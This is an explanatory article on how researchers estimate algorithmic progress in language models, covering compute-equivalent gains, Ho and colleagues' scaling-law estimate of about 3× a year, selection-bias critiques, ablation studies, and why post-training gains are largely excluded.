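# How algorithmic progress in language models is measured, and whether the estimates include post-training gains

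## What is being measured, and the choices that set an estimate's scope

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the amount of computation developers need to reach a given level of performance. For example, if a developer in 2025 trained a language model to the same standard as a 2024 model with a third as many arithmetic operations, algorithmic progress over that year was a factor of 3. The term includes better training data as well as better algorithms, which is why Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses "software progress" instead. Faster and cheaper chips don't count, because they lower the price of each operation without changing the number of operations needed.

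Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from about 2 to about 60 times a year. Over three years, those rates compound to compute savings of 8 times and 216,000 times, so forecasters who use them need to know what they include. The estimates differ partly because of statistical noise and partly because they count different things. The most important difference is whether they include post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

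No published estimate fully covers post-training. The most cited figure, about 3× per year, leaves it out. Later estimates based on benchmark scores capture some of the ability that post-training adds, but mostly omit the computation that developers use for it.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. The first stage, pre-training, usually takes the most computation. The network processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or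 hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information about language and the world but does little except continue a text.

Post-training starts from the base model. Developers may train it further on examples of good answers, which is supervised fine-tuning, or have it produce answers and reward the better ones, which is reinforcement learning. The reward can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Developers also use post-training to make reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. These models use more computation on each question. Researchers call the computation used to answer questions test-time compute, to distinguish it from training compute. Another common technique is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of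 a "teacher" model, usually a larger one.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses a wider term, "post-training enhancements", for any technique that improves a model after its initial training. Examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, access to a calculator or web browser, software that passes work between several copies of a model, and methods for picking the best of many candidate answers. Some of these involve no training.

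Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025.

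Researchers usually measure how good the resulting model is by its loss or its benchmark scores. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when it assigned a low probability to the actual one. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, such as the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the score is typically the share the model gets right.

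Loss falls in a regular way as models grow, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity. Ho and colleagues start from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as N and D rise. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. Once these are fitted, researchers can estimate what loss a larger model would reach without training it. They can also use the equation in reverse to estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to reach a target loss. Much of the literature on algorithmic progress depends on this reverse calculation.

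### Compute saved at fixed performance

Researchers mostly report progress as higher test scores. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) explained why these scores are hard to combine into a rate of progress. Different tests use different units, and even on one test, going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. A record score may also owe more to greater computing power than to better algorithms, and most papers don't separate the two. Tests also become too easy to measure further progress, some much sooner than others. Models took 15 years to reach human level on a classic set of handwritten digits, but only nine months on GLUE, a language benchmark.

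An older method from computer science avoids these problems. To compare two sorting algorithms, computer scientists count the steps each takes to sort the same list. Hernandez and Brown applied this method to machine learning by holding performance constant and measuring how the compute needed to reach it changed.

Davidson and colleagues turned the idea into a general measure, the compute-equivalent gain. With training compute C, the best model reaches performance p without the improvement under study and p* with it. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute that the unimproved method would need to reach p*. In their toy example, the improved model does as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute, so the gain is 5. Ho and colleagues follow the same convention, so an innovation that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss has a gain of 2.

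On a graph of capability against training compute, where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies compute by ten, the old method gives a rising line. A better method shifts that line to the left, and the width of the shift is the gain. For example, if the old method scores 60% with 10²⁴ FLOP and 70% with 5 × 10²⁴, and the new method scores 70% with 10²⁴, the shift is a factor of 5. A developer can then reach 60% with only 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or keep using 10²⁴ and score 70% instead of 60%.

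That last figure is the developer's effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain since a reference date. It lets forecasters combine the effects of more compute and better methods in one number.

The picture assumes that the new line is parallel to the old one, which is often not the case. If the new line is steeper, the gain is larger at high compute than at low compute, and no single factor describes the innovation. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that some of the largest gains grow with compute in this way. A gain on one benchmark also may not carry over to others. Teaching a model to use a calculator may be worth a fivefold increase in compute on arithmetic questions and nothing on history questions, whereas five times more pre-training would help somewhat with both.

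### Halving times and yearly factors

Some papers report progress as a factor per year, and others as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance to fall by half. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h), so h = 12 × ln 2 / ln(factor).

| Halving time | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times |
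| 12 months | 2 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times |
| 4.6 months | 6 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times |
| 2 months | 64 times |

A given change in halving time has a larger effect on the yearly factor when the halving time is short. Cutting it from 12 months to 11 raises the yearly factor only from 2 to 2.1, but cutting it from 3 months to 2 raises the factor from 16 to 64. Estimates of fast progress can therefore have very different yearly factors even when their halving times differ by a few weeks.

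Some estimates are given in orders of magnitude per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of 10. Economists often use log points, and raising e to the number of log points gives the growth factor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a baseline of 0.92 log points a year for efficiency progress, which is equivalent to 2.5 times a year or a halving time of nine months. A "doubling time for effective compute" that counts only algorithms is the same as the halving time. If it also includes growth in physical compute, it no longer measures algorithmic progress.

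### From AlexNet to language models

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as their fixed standard. Their version reached 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, meaning that the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. They then counted the operations that each of several later networks, mostly existing open-source versions, needed in training to match that accuracy.

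AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training images at about 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion to match its performance. The compute required therefore fell by a factor of (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44, in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

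Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that the figure depends on training details. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. A modest change to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large an adjustment the network makes at each step, often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4. The rate of progress also varied by task. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means the compute required halved around every six months.

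Hernandez and Brown also made an early calculation of effective compute. The compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the efficiency of training a model to AlexNet-level performance had improved 25-fold by 2018. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of the paper speculative and thought 25 was probably too low, because their measure only counts efficiency gains made after a capability is first achieved. It therefore leaves out AlexNet's own large advance over earlier image classifiers.

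For forecasting, estimates from language models have since largely replaced those from image classification. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) relies on language-model results, including an estimate of 6 times a year, and multiplies gains from algorithms, hardware and investment to get effective compute that grows about tenfold annually. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Bengio and colleagues give policymakers a figure of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Tadepalli still pools an ImageNet estimate with the language-model ones. The switch makes sense because people now want to forecast language models, but it made progress harder to measure. An image classifier has one task and, in the AlexNet study, one training run from scratch. With a modern language model, it is not obvious what counts as performance or which compute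 to include.

### Three choices that fix the scope

The performance measure used in an estimate determines which gains the estimate can capture. Loss on ordinary text suits pre-training well, because pre-training optimises text prediction, but it captures almost none of the gains from other sources. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, or rewarding it for correct proofs, need not make it better at predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article, and the usual loss figures do not reflect the benefit of a web browser or a better prompt. Ho and colleagues, who use loss to estimate progress of about 3 times a year, explicitly exclude post-training enhancements.

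Benchmark scores can reflect all of these if the testers let the model use them. For example, a test that allows long chains of thought captures gains from reasoning training that a test limited to short answers may miss. But developers can also raise scores by tuning a model to well-known benchmarks without making it much more useful. Both kinds of estimate include the effects of better data. Ho and colleagues note that they cannot tell with their method whether newer models need less data because the data improved or because the algorithms use it better.

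Another choice is which compute to count. Most datasets record something close to the pre-training compute of the final model. To varying degrees, they leave out the compute used for post-training, for training any teacher model, for earlier failed and exploratory runs, and for inference.

The same two models can give different but correct estimates of algorithmic progress, depending on which compute is counted and whether performance is measured by benchmark score or by loss. In a hypothetical example, an older model used 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and almost no post-training. A newer one reaches the same benchmark score with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and another 2 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning. Pre-training compute fell by a factor of 5, but total training compute fell by a factor of 2.5. If the newer model's loss before post-training matches what the older method would have reached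 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an estimate based on loss would put the gain at a factor of 2.

The figure of 5 calls for caution because it includes the gains from reinforcement learning but not the compute used to produce them. Several published estimates have the same problem to some degree, since companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for post-training. If post-training took the same share of compute in every model, the omission would cancel out when dividing old compute by new, but that share has been growing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers scaled up pre-training from 2018 to 2023, by a factor of a million between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-4, and have since shifted to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning. Counting only pre-training compute therefore captures nearly all the training compute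 of a model from 2020, but may miss a good deal of a reasoning model's.

Teacher models raise the same problem more acutely. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. On the usual accounting, that is a more than 30-fold gain in compute efficiency. But DistilBERT could not have been trained without BERT, so someone starting with neither would need 103% of BERT's training compute to produce it. Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on whether the teacher is already available.

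Estimates can also leave out the compute used for experiments. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final run, and pointed out that some of the later networks came out of an automated search whose compute their figure excludes. The omission is probably large for language models, given the finding in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Test-time compute is hard to account for because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, whereas the cost of answering recurs with each use, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out. If a reasoning model matches an older model's performance with a tenth of the training compute but writes ten times as much per answer, some of the compute saved in training is used for answering instead. No single rate converts between training and test-time compute, because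 the rate depends on how many questions the model will answer.

An estimate's scope also depends on whether it measures catch-up or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to repeat an already achieved capability falls. Frontier progress is how much better algorithms raise the best achievable capability at a given amount of compute. On the diagram, catch-up progress is the horizontal distance between the old and new lines at an already achieved capability, and frontier progress is the vertical distance at the largest compute budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the corresponding effects the access effect and the performance effect. It defines both in dollars, so they also include the effect of cheaper chips. One of its examples of the access effect is GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million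 to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

As long as the lines are parallel, one factor describes both catch-up and frontier progress. Distillation can speed up catch-up without advancing the frontier. If the largest model anyone has trained used 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling it can give others nearly the same abilities with far less compute, but it doesn't give anyone a better model at 10²⁵ FLOP. Conversely, an innovation that only helps at very large scale improves the best available model but does little for a small developer trying to reproduce last year's best model.

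Catch-up is also much easier to observe than frontier progress. Measuring it requires a list of models with their release dates, scores and training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating a counterfactual, such as how much compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to reach the abilities of 2018, and nobody ran that experiment. Hernandez and Brown considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with an enormous computer, but dropped the question because the answer was unobservable. Researchers instead extrapolate using scaling laws.

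Most of the direct evidence concerns catch-up, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a reason not to use it to forecast progress at the frontier. The paper attributes frontier advances mainly to growth in training compute, and finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier. A regulator who wants to know when a small firm will be able to reproduce today's leading model needs the catch-up rate. Someone asking how far the leading developer could get next year on the same computers needs the frontier rate, which could be a good deal lower.

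## Statistical models fitted to the losses of past language models

The figure of about 3 times a year comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted a formula to the published losses of more than 200 language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. That is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 64.

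Fitting a formula avoids a weakness in the AlexNet method, which measured progress at a single level of accuracy. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed that the halving time for image classifiers depends heavily on the level chosen, falling from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 5.4 months at 84% and 0.7 months at 88%. Instead of choosing a single level, they fitted one scaling law to all the models at once. The language-model paper, which they both also worked on, uses the same approach.

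### The dataset

Ho and colleagues compared models from across eleven years by their perplexity on three collections of English text that researchers had used throughout that period. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank is an older collection of mostly newspaper text. The team gathered over 400 models, mainly from about 200 published papers, and tested 25 of them itself. The formula requires each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size, which the team had for 231 models. The main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper, so that papers with many close variants don't get too much weight.

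They left out distilled models and models that look up stored text as they predict, because they expected these to scale differently. Leaving out distilled models also avoids undercounting compute by missing what the teacher model used.

Changes in how researchers trained and tested models over the period pose a harder problem. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which switching from whole words to pieces of words cut an older network's perplexity by about 30%. In another, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a small GPT-3 replica cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. In their fitted model, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so either change could look like three or four years of progress.

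They argue that such changes happened once or affected few models, and so can't explain a steady decline. Two checks support this. Adding a term for vocabulary size changed the estimated halving time only from 8.4 months to 8.0. In a later version of the analysis, they kept only the models trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, about 85% of the total. This changed the halving time from 6.1 months to 5.7.

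### From a scaling law to a halving time

The method starts from the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in which loss falls as parameters N and data D grow. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more parameters and more data. A model from year Y performs as if it had these larger quantities:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly rates at which efficiency grows. Putting N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law gives the formula that the team fitted:

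L = E + (A/N^α_param) × exp(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) × exp(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

The exponents α_param and β_data measure how much the loss falls with scale, and α_year and β_year measure how much it falls with time at fixed scale. Dividing each time coefficient by its corresponding scale coefficient converts a year of progress into an equivalent increase in scale, which gives α′ = α_year/α_param and β′ = β_year/β_data.

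For example, the first version of the paper gives β_data as 0.040 and β_year as 0.036. Multiplying the data by e, or about 2.7, shrinks the data term by about 4%. A year of progress with the same amount of data shrinks it by about 3.5%. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying the data by e^(0.036/0.040) = e^0.9, or about 2.5.

The parameter term adds little, with α_year at 0.004 and α_param at 0.068. Because training compute is roughly 6ND, the two rates add up:

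- Parameters: 0.004/0.068 ≈ 0.06 a year
- Data: 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 a year
- Compute: 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 a year

The compute needed to reach a fixed loss therefore falls by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year. The halving time is 12 × ln 2/0.96, or about 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, the median from refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the dataset.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the coefficients because it divides one small number by another. In the later version of the paper, β_data falls by about 0.01 to 0.030 and β_year rises by about 0.002 to 0.038, which shortens the halving time for data from 9.2 months to 6.6.

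The total is also more reliable than the split between parameters and data. Neither α_year nor β_year is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. In the resamples, when one is high the other tends to be low, so their combined effect varies less than either one. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later wrote in an Epoch AI newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes led it to attribute most of the gains to parameters instead of data. The fit is therefore weak evidence that better data drove most of the progress.

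### How the team chose its formula

Ho and colleagues compared 15 versions of the formula. Some versions gave each text collection its own constants, and some allowed progress only in the use of parameters or only in the use of data. Others let the exponents change over time, or gave Transformers different exponents from older networks. They combined each version with six strengths of regularisation, a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, which gave 90 candidates.

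They compared the candidate formulas by leave-one-out cross-validation, which meant removing one language model from the dataset, fitting the formula to the rest, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for every model. In their preferred version, A and B differ between text collections, but the exponents and rates of progress are the same for all three. It explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses. Another version had almost the same prediction error (0.0485 against 0.0486), but used two more parameters and gave each text collection its own rate of progress.

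Versions with no algorithmic progress had errors of at least 0.063, so the data support some improvement over time beyond the effects of scale, but they are weaker evidence about its form. A version in which progress only changed the exponents predicted no better than one without progress, and Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents had mattered little. But a version that allowed both kinds of progress predicted as well as the preferred one. The form matters because constant exponents imply that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, whereas *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes close to 90% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that save a larger proportion at larger scales.

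The preferred version also omits the loss floor, E, because the dataset was too noisy to estimate it. A version that includes the floor gives a halving time of 8.8 months.

### Why one version gives 5 to 14 months and the other 2 to 22

The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and in revised form at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later that year. Both versions give a central estimate of about eight months, but the confidence interval in the abstract widened from 5–14 months in the preprint to 2–22 months in the revision.

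| Version | Preferred formula | Several formulas pooled | Interval in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5–14.3) | 7.8 months (95% interval 1.5–17.6) | 5–14 months, from the preferred formula |
| NeurIPS | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3–11.3) | 7.5 months (90% interval 1.7–22.5) | 2–22 months, from the pooled formulas |

The range widened mostly because the abstract now reports a different interval. The range of 5 to 14 months assumes that the preferred formula is correct and covers only the uncertainty from the choice of language models in the sample. The range of 2 to 22 months also covers uncertainty about the formula. The preprint already contained a pooled interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is nearly as wide.

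Ho and colleagues give two further reasons. They rechecked the dataset and corrected errors, and they changed how they pooled the results. The preprint used the ten best combinations of formula and regularisation strength, so one formula could appear several times. The NeurIPS version uses each formula once, at its best regularisation strength, so it better represents the disagreement between formulas.

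The NeurIPS version describes its pooled interval as 95% in the main text but 90% in the abstract and an appendix. The 90% label is probably right, because a footnote comparing the results with the preprint's 95% intervals gives a wider pooled range of 0.9 to 24.6 months. Epoch AI's later summary of the literature lists the estimate as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×.

The wider interval is better for forecasting because nobody knows which formula is correct, but it still leaves out some choices, such as how to measure data. Ho and colleagues used the size of the dataset, although many developers train on the same text several times. When the team instead counted every token a model processed, including repeats, the median halving time in the NeurIPS version fell to 3.0 months. When it also assumed a single pass wherever the number of passes was unknown, the median fell to 1.7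 months and the interval included the possibility of no progress. The team distrusts these variants because repeated text improves a model less each time, and some papers reported hundreds of passes.

The paper also compares models directly, without a scaling law, by finding later models with about the same perplexity as a reference model and measuring how training compute fell over time. It halved every 11.7 months for models matching Megatron-LM, a large language model from 2019, and every 16.6 months for those matching ALiBi. These rates correspond to factors of about 2.0 and 1.7 a year, well below the 3.9 from the preferred formula in the same version of the paper. However, each comparison uses only a handful of models, and similar comparisons in the preprint gave halving times from 5.9 to 14.9 months.

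### How much came from compute and how much from algorithms

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to increasing compute about 22,000-fold, since nine years at a halving time of 7.5 months contain 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for slightly under two-thirds of that growth.

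The 22,000 figure is very sensitive to the estimated halving time. The preprint's preferred estimate of 8.4 months would give about 7,400, and the NeurIPS version's 6.1 months would give over 200,000. The figure is also an extrapolation. The team points out that no pair of models in its dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and it wouldn't expect to find one, because early researchers didn't use enormous amounts of compute. In particular, the paper offers no good evidence that modern methods could make a very small model perform like a much larger one.

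The team also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide credit for the improvement in perplexity among factors that act together. The method adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the result. By this measure, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

The share of improvement that came from algorithms fell over time. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, two older designs that read text one token at a time, but only about 7% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think the most likely reason is that developers began to scale up compute much faster around 2018, since they found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. However, their test was weak and could have missed a moderate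 change in speed.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates the value of the Transformer by adding a term to its scaling law that lowers the predicted loss for every Transformer. The dataset contained 103 Transformers and 127 other models. In the preprint, the Transformer reduces loss by 4.6%. Because loss falls very slowly with compute in the fitted scaling law, an older design would need 7.2 times as much compute to match it (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). The NeurIPS version gives 9.6 times, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Either figure is equivalent to about two years of average progress. The true value may be higher for long documents, which Transformers handle better than older networks.

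The other innovation whose value they estimated was Chinchilla scaling, named after a 2022 model from Google DeepMind. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had published a scaling law that favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. GPT-3, for example, was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla researchers found that a smaller model trained on more data performs better for the same compute.

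Ho and colleagues calculated this gain rather than estimating it from their dataset. They worked out the lowest loss a developer could reach by following the older advice, and then how much compute the newer law would need for the same loss. In the preprint, the reduction in compute ranged from a factor of 1.75 for a model trained with as much compute as GPT-2 to a factor of 4 for one on the scale of PaLM, a very large Google model from 2022. Epoch AI described this as 8 to 16 months of progress. The NeurIPS version cut the estimates to 1.25 and 1.6, or about three to five months of progress. Descriptions of Chinchilla as a year's worth of progress therefore rely on the older, higher estimates.

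### Why the estimate excludes post-training

The preprint states that "we are not considering 'post-training enhancements', such as chain-of-thought prompting". It also lists better fine-tuning and methods that search through possible answers among the excluded enhancements. The NeurIPS version repeats the exclusion in a footnote. Readers can easily miss this exclusion when other sources present the result as the rate of algorithmic progress in language models.

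Adding more recent models would not have captured most of these post-training gains, because in a perplexity test the model only predicts a fixed text and never writes an answer. Chain-of-thought prompting helps by getting a model to write out intermediate steps, and search helps by choosing among several answers, so neither applies to this kind of test. The model also can't use a calculator or run a program.

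Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do change the model's parameters, so they can raise or lower its perplexity. A model that becomes much better at mathematics this way may predict Wikipedia text no better than before, or worse. The formula would then show no progress or a decline.

Some techniques outside ordinary pre-training do affect perplexity. A few models adapt to the test text while they read it, which can lower perplexity by around 10%. Developers had also fine-tuned some models on text, and the team generally counted the fine-tuning data toward the size of the training set. These exceptions are small and have little in common with the post-training that produces today's assistants and reasoning models.

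The estimate of 3 times a year is therefore best read as a rate for pre-training alone, up to 2023. It doesn't measure progress in post-training, and forecasters can't assume that the two rates are similar. To capture any post-training gains, researchers need another measure of performance, such as the combined benchmark scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

### Selection bias

Even as an estimate for pre-training, the figure depends on the clearly untrue assumption that all developers publishing at the same time have equally good algorithms, because the formula makes algorithmic quality depend only on the date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that differences between developers could seriously distort the result. Developers can use small experiments to find out how good their algorithms are before they decide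 how much compute and data to use in a large run. The scale of a model then partly depends on algorithmic quality, which the dataset doesn't record.

The direction of the bias depends on whether developers with better algorithms use more data or less. Suppose they use more, perhaps because companies with good data engineering tend to be good at algorithms too. Models trained on more data then do better partly because of their algorithms, but the fit attributes the whole difference to data. The estimate of β_data is therefore too high, and since the rate of progress is β_year/β_data, progress looks slower than it was.

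Better algorithms could also lead a developer to use less data. In Whitfill's hypothetical example of Anthropic and xAI, Anthropic only wants to be in the lead, and its algorithms are good enough to produce the best model with a modest dataset, so it has no reason to use more. Across many such cases, extra data would appear to help less than it does, so the estimate of β_data would be too low and progress would look faster than it was. Whitfill thinks it is hard to know which pattern is more common.

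To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and publication dates from Ho and colleagues' data. Whitfill generated artificial losses in which data efficiency improved by 45% a year, a halving time of about 18 months. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% a year (a halving time of about 50 months) when the correlation between algorithmic quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% a year (about 9 months) when it was −0.5.

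Ho and colleagues found a rate of 90% a year for data efficiency, so a moderate negative correlation could have produced their result even if the true rate was only half as high. The simulation doesn't show that this happened. Whitfill also had to assume how much algorithms differ between developers, which affects the size of the bias, and warns readers not to take the exact magnitudes too seriously.

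### The possible ninefold overstatement

Whitfill also offers some evidence about the actual direction of the bias. Researchers can remove the selection problem by running experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary the amount of data. Such experiments, including those behind Chinchilla, give a β_data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. If the experimental figure is right and β_year stays the same, Ho and colleagues have overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine.

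The factor of nine divides the exponential rate, so the halving time would lengthen from 8 months to about 72, and the yearly factor would fall from 2.8 to about 1.1. Algorithmic progress in pre-training would then have been very slow. Whitfill calls this a "first-pass" argument and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and explained it differently. About 80% of the models in their dataset with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, the Chinchilla scaling law and OpenAI's older one have similar slopes, although their exponents are very different. The two laws diverge clearly only for smaller and larger models, so the dataset may have too few models at the extremes to identify the right exponent.

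They also considered whether leaving out the floor, E, had made the exponent too small. A curve that levels off towards a floor looks flatter when the fitted formula doesn't include one. The team gave this explanation little weight, because the exponents hardly changed when it added a floor. But the floor in that fit came out at about zero for WikiText-103, so the check doesn't show how a substantial floor would affect the exponents. If the missing floor is part of the explanation, the ninefold correction is too large, because leaving out the floor would shrink β_year along with β_data, and much of the error would cancel in their ratio.

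There is another reason to doubt that selection explains the whole gap. Whitfill's equations imply that if selection makes β_data too low, it also makes β_year too high, because datasets grew over time and the fitted β_year includes some of their effect. Correcting β_data from 0.04 to 0.37 would then require subtracting 0.33 times the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size from β_year. Since β_year is only 0.036, the result would be negative if datasets had grown by more than about 12% a year. They grew far faster than that, and a negative β_year would mean that algorithms got worse, which is very unlikely.

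In the direct comparisons, which don't use the exponents, compute requirements halved every 12 to 17 months. This also fits poorly with a halving time of six years. The comparisons have selection problems of their own, but they make a ninefold overstatement look unlikely. An overstatement by a factor of about two is easier to believe, and would mean that the yearly factor was about 1.7 instead of 2.8.

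In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho accepted that the assumption of equal algorithms was "clearly false" and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code, which Ho said made little difference to the numbers. Ho still thinks progress is probably several-fold a year, partly because estimates using different methods and data also suggest fast progress.

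This agreement is limited reassurance, because most of those estimates also rely on models whose developers chose the scale themselves. Whitfill's objection applies to nearly all of them, so they could be biased in the same direction. Researchers could address this by finding something that changed how much compute developers used without affecting their algorithms, such as an unexpected chip shortage, or by running experiments in which they set the algorithm and the compute themselves.

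## Training experiments that test innovations one at a time

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by training the models themselves. In an ablation experiment, they train two models that differ in one component but are otherwise identical, including in size and training data. During each run, they record the loss on text kept out of training and plot it against the compute used so far. They then pick a loss that both models reach. The compute-equivalent gain is the compute the model with the older component needed to reach that loss, divided by the compute the other model needed.

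Because the researchers choose both the algorithm and the amount of compute, they can't mistake a developer's skill for an effect of scale. But every comparison takes new training runs, so academic teams can usually afford only small models. Researchers also have to tune each version separately, since a learning rate that suits one design may work poorly for another.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT report the main experiments of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from historical data.

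### Small gains from individual innovations

Gundlach and colleagues started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters that contained all the modern components they wanted to test. They replaced one component at a time with its predecessor and tried several learning rates for each version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version achieved.

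| Innovation | What it changes | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalisation | Rescales the network's internal signals before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Replaces plain gradient descent as the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | Represents the order of tokens in a new way | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Changes the formula that the network's layers apply to their signals | 1.17 |
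| RMSNorm | Simplifies the rescaling formula | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change how the size of the adjustments varies over a run | under 1.05 |

In these experiments, combining innovations improved efficiency by less than the product of their separate gains. Most researchers assume that such gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold improvement together give a sixfold one. The team tested this by building a "Retro Transformer", close to the original 2017 design, with four components reverted at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro version, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted gain was a factor of 21.7 and the measured gain was a factor of 7.9.

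Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing one component from a modern network may hurt performance more than adding it originally helped. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. The size of the overlap is uncertain, however. When the team compared individual training curves instead of fitted lines, the modern Transformer's advantage over the Retro version was 2.7, much closer to the prediction.

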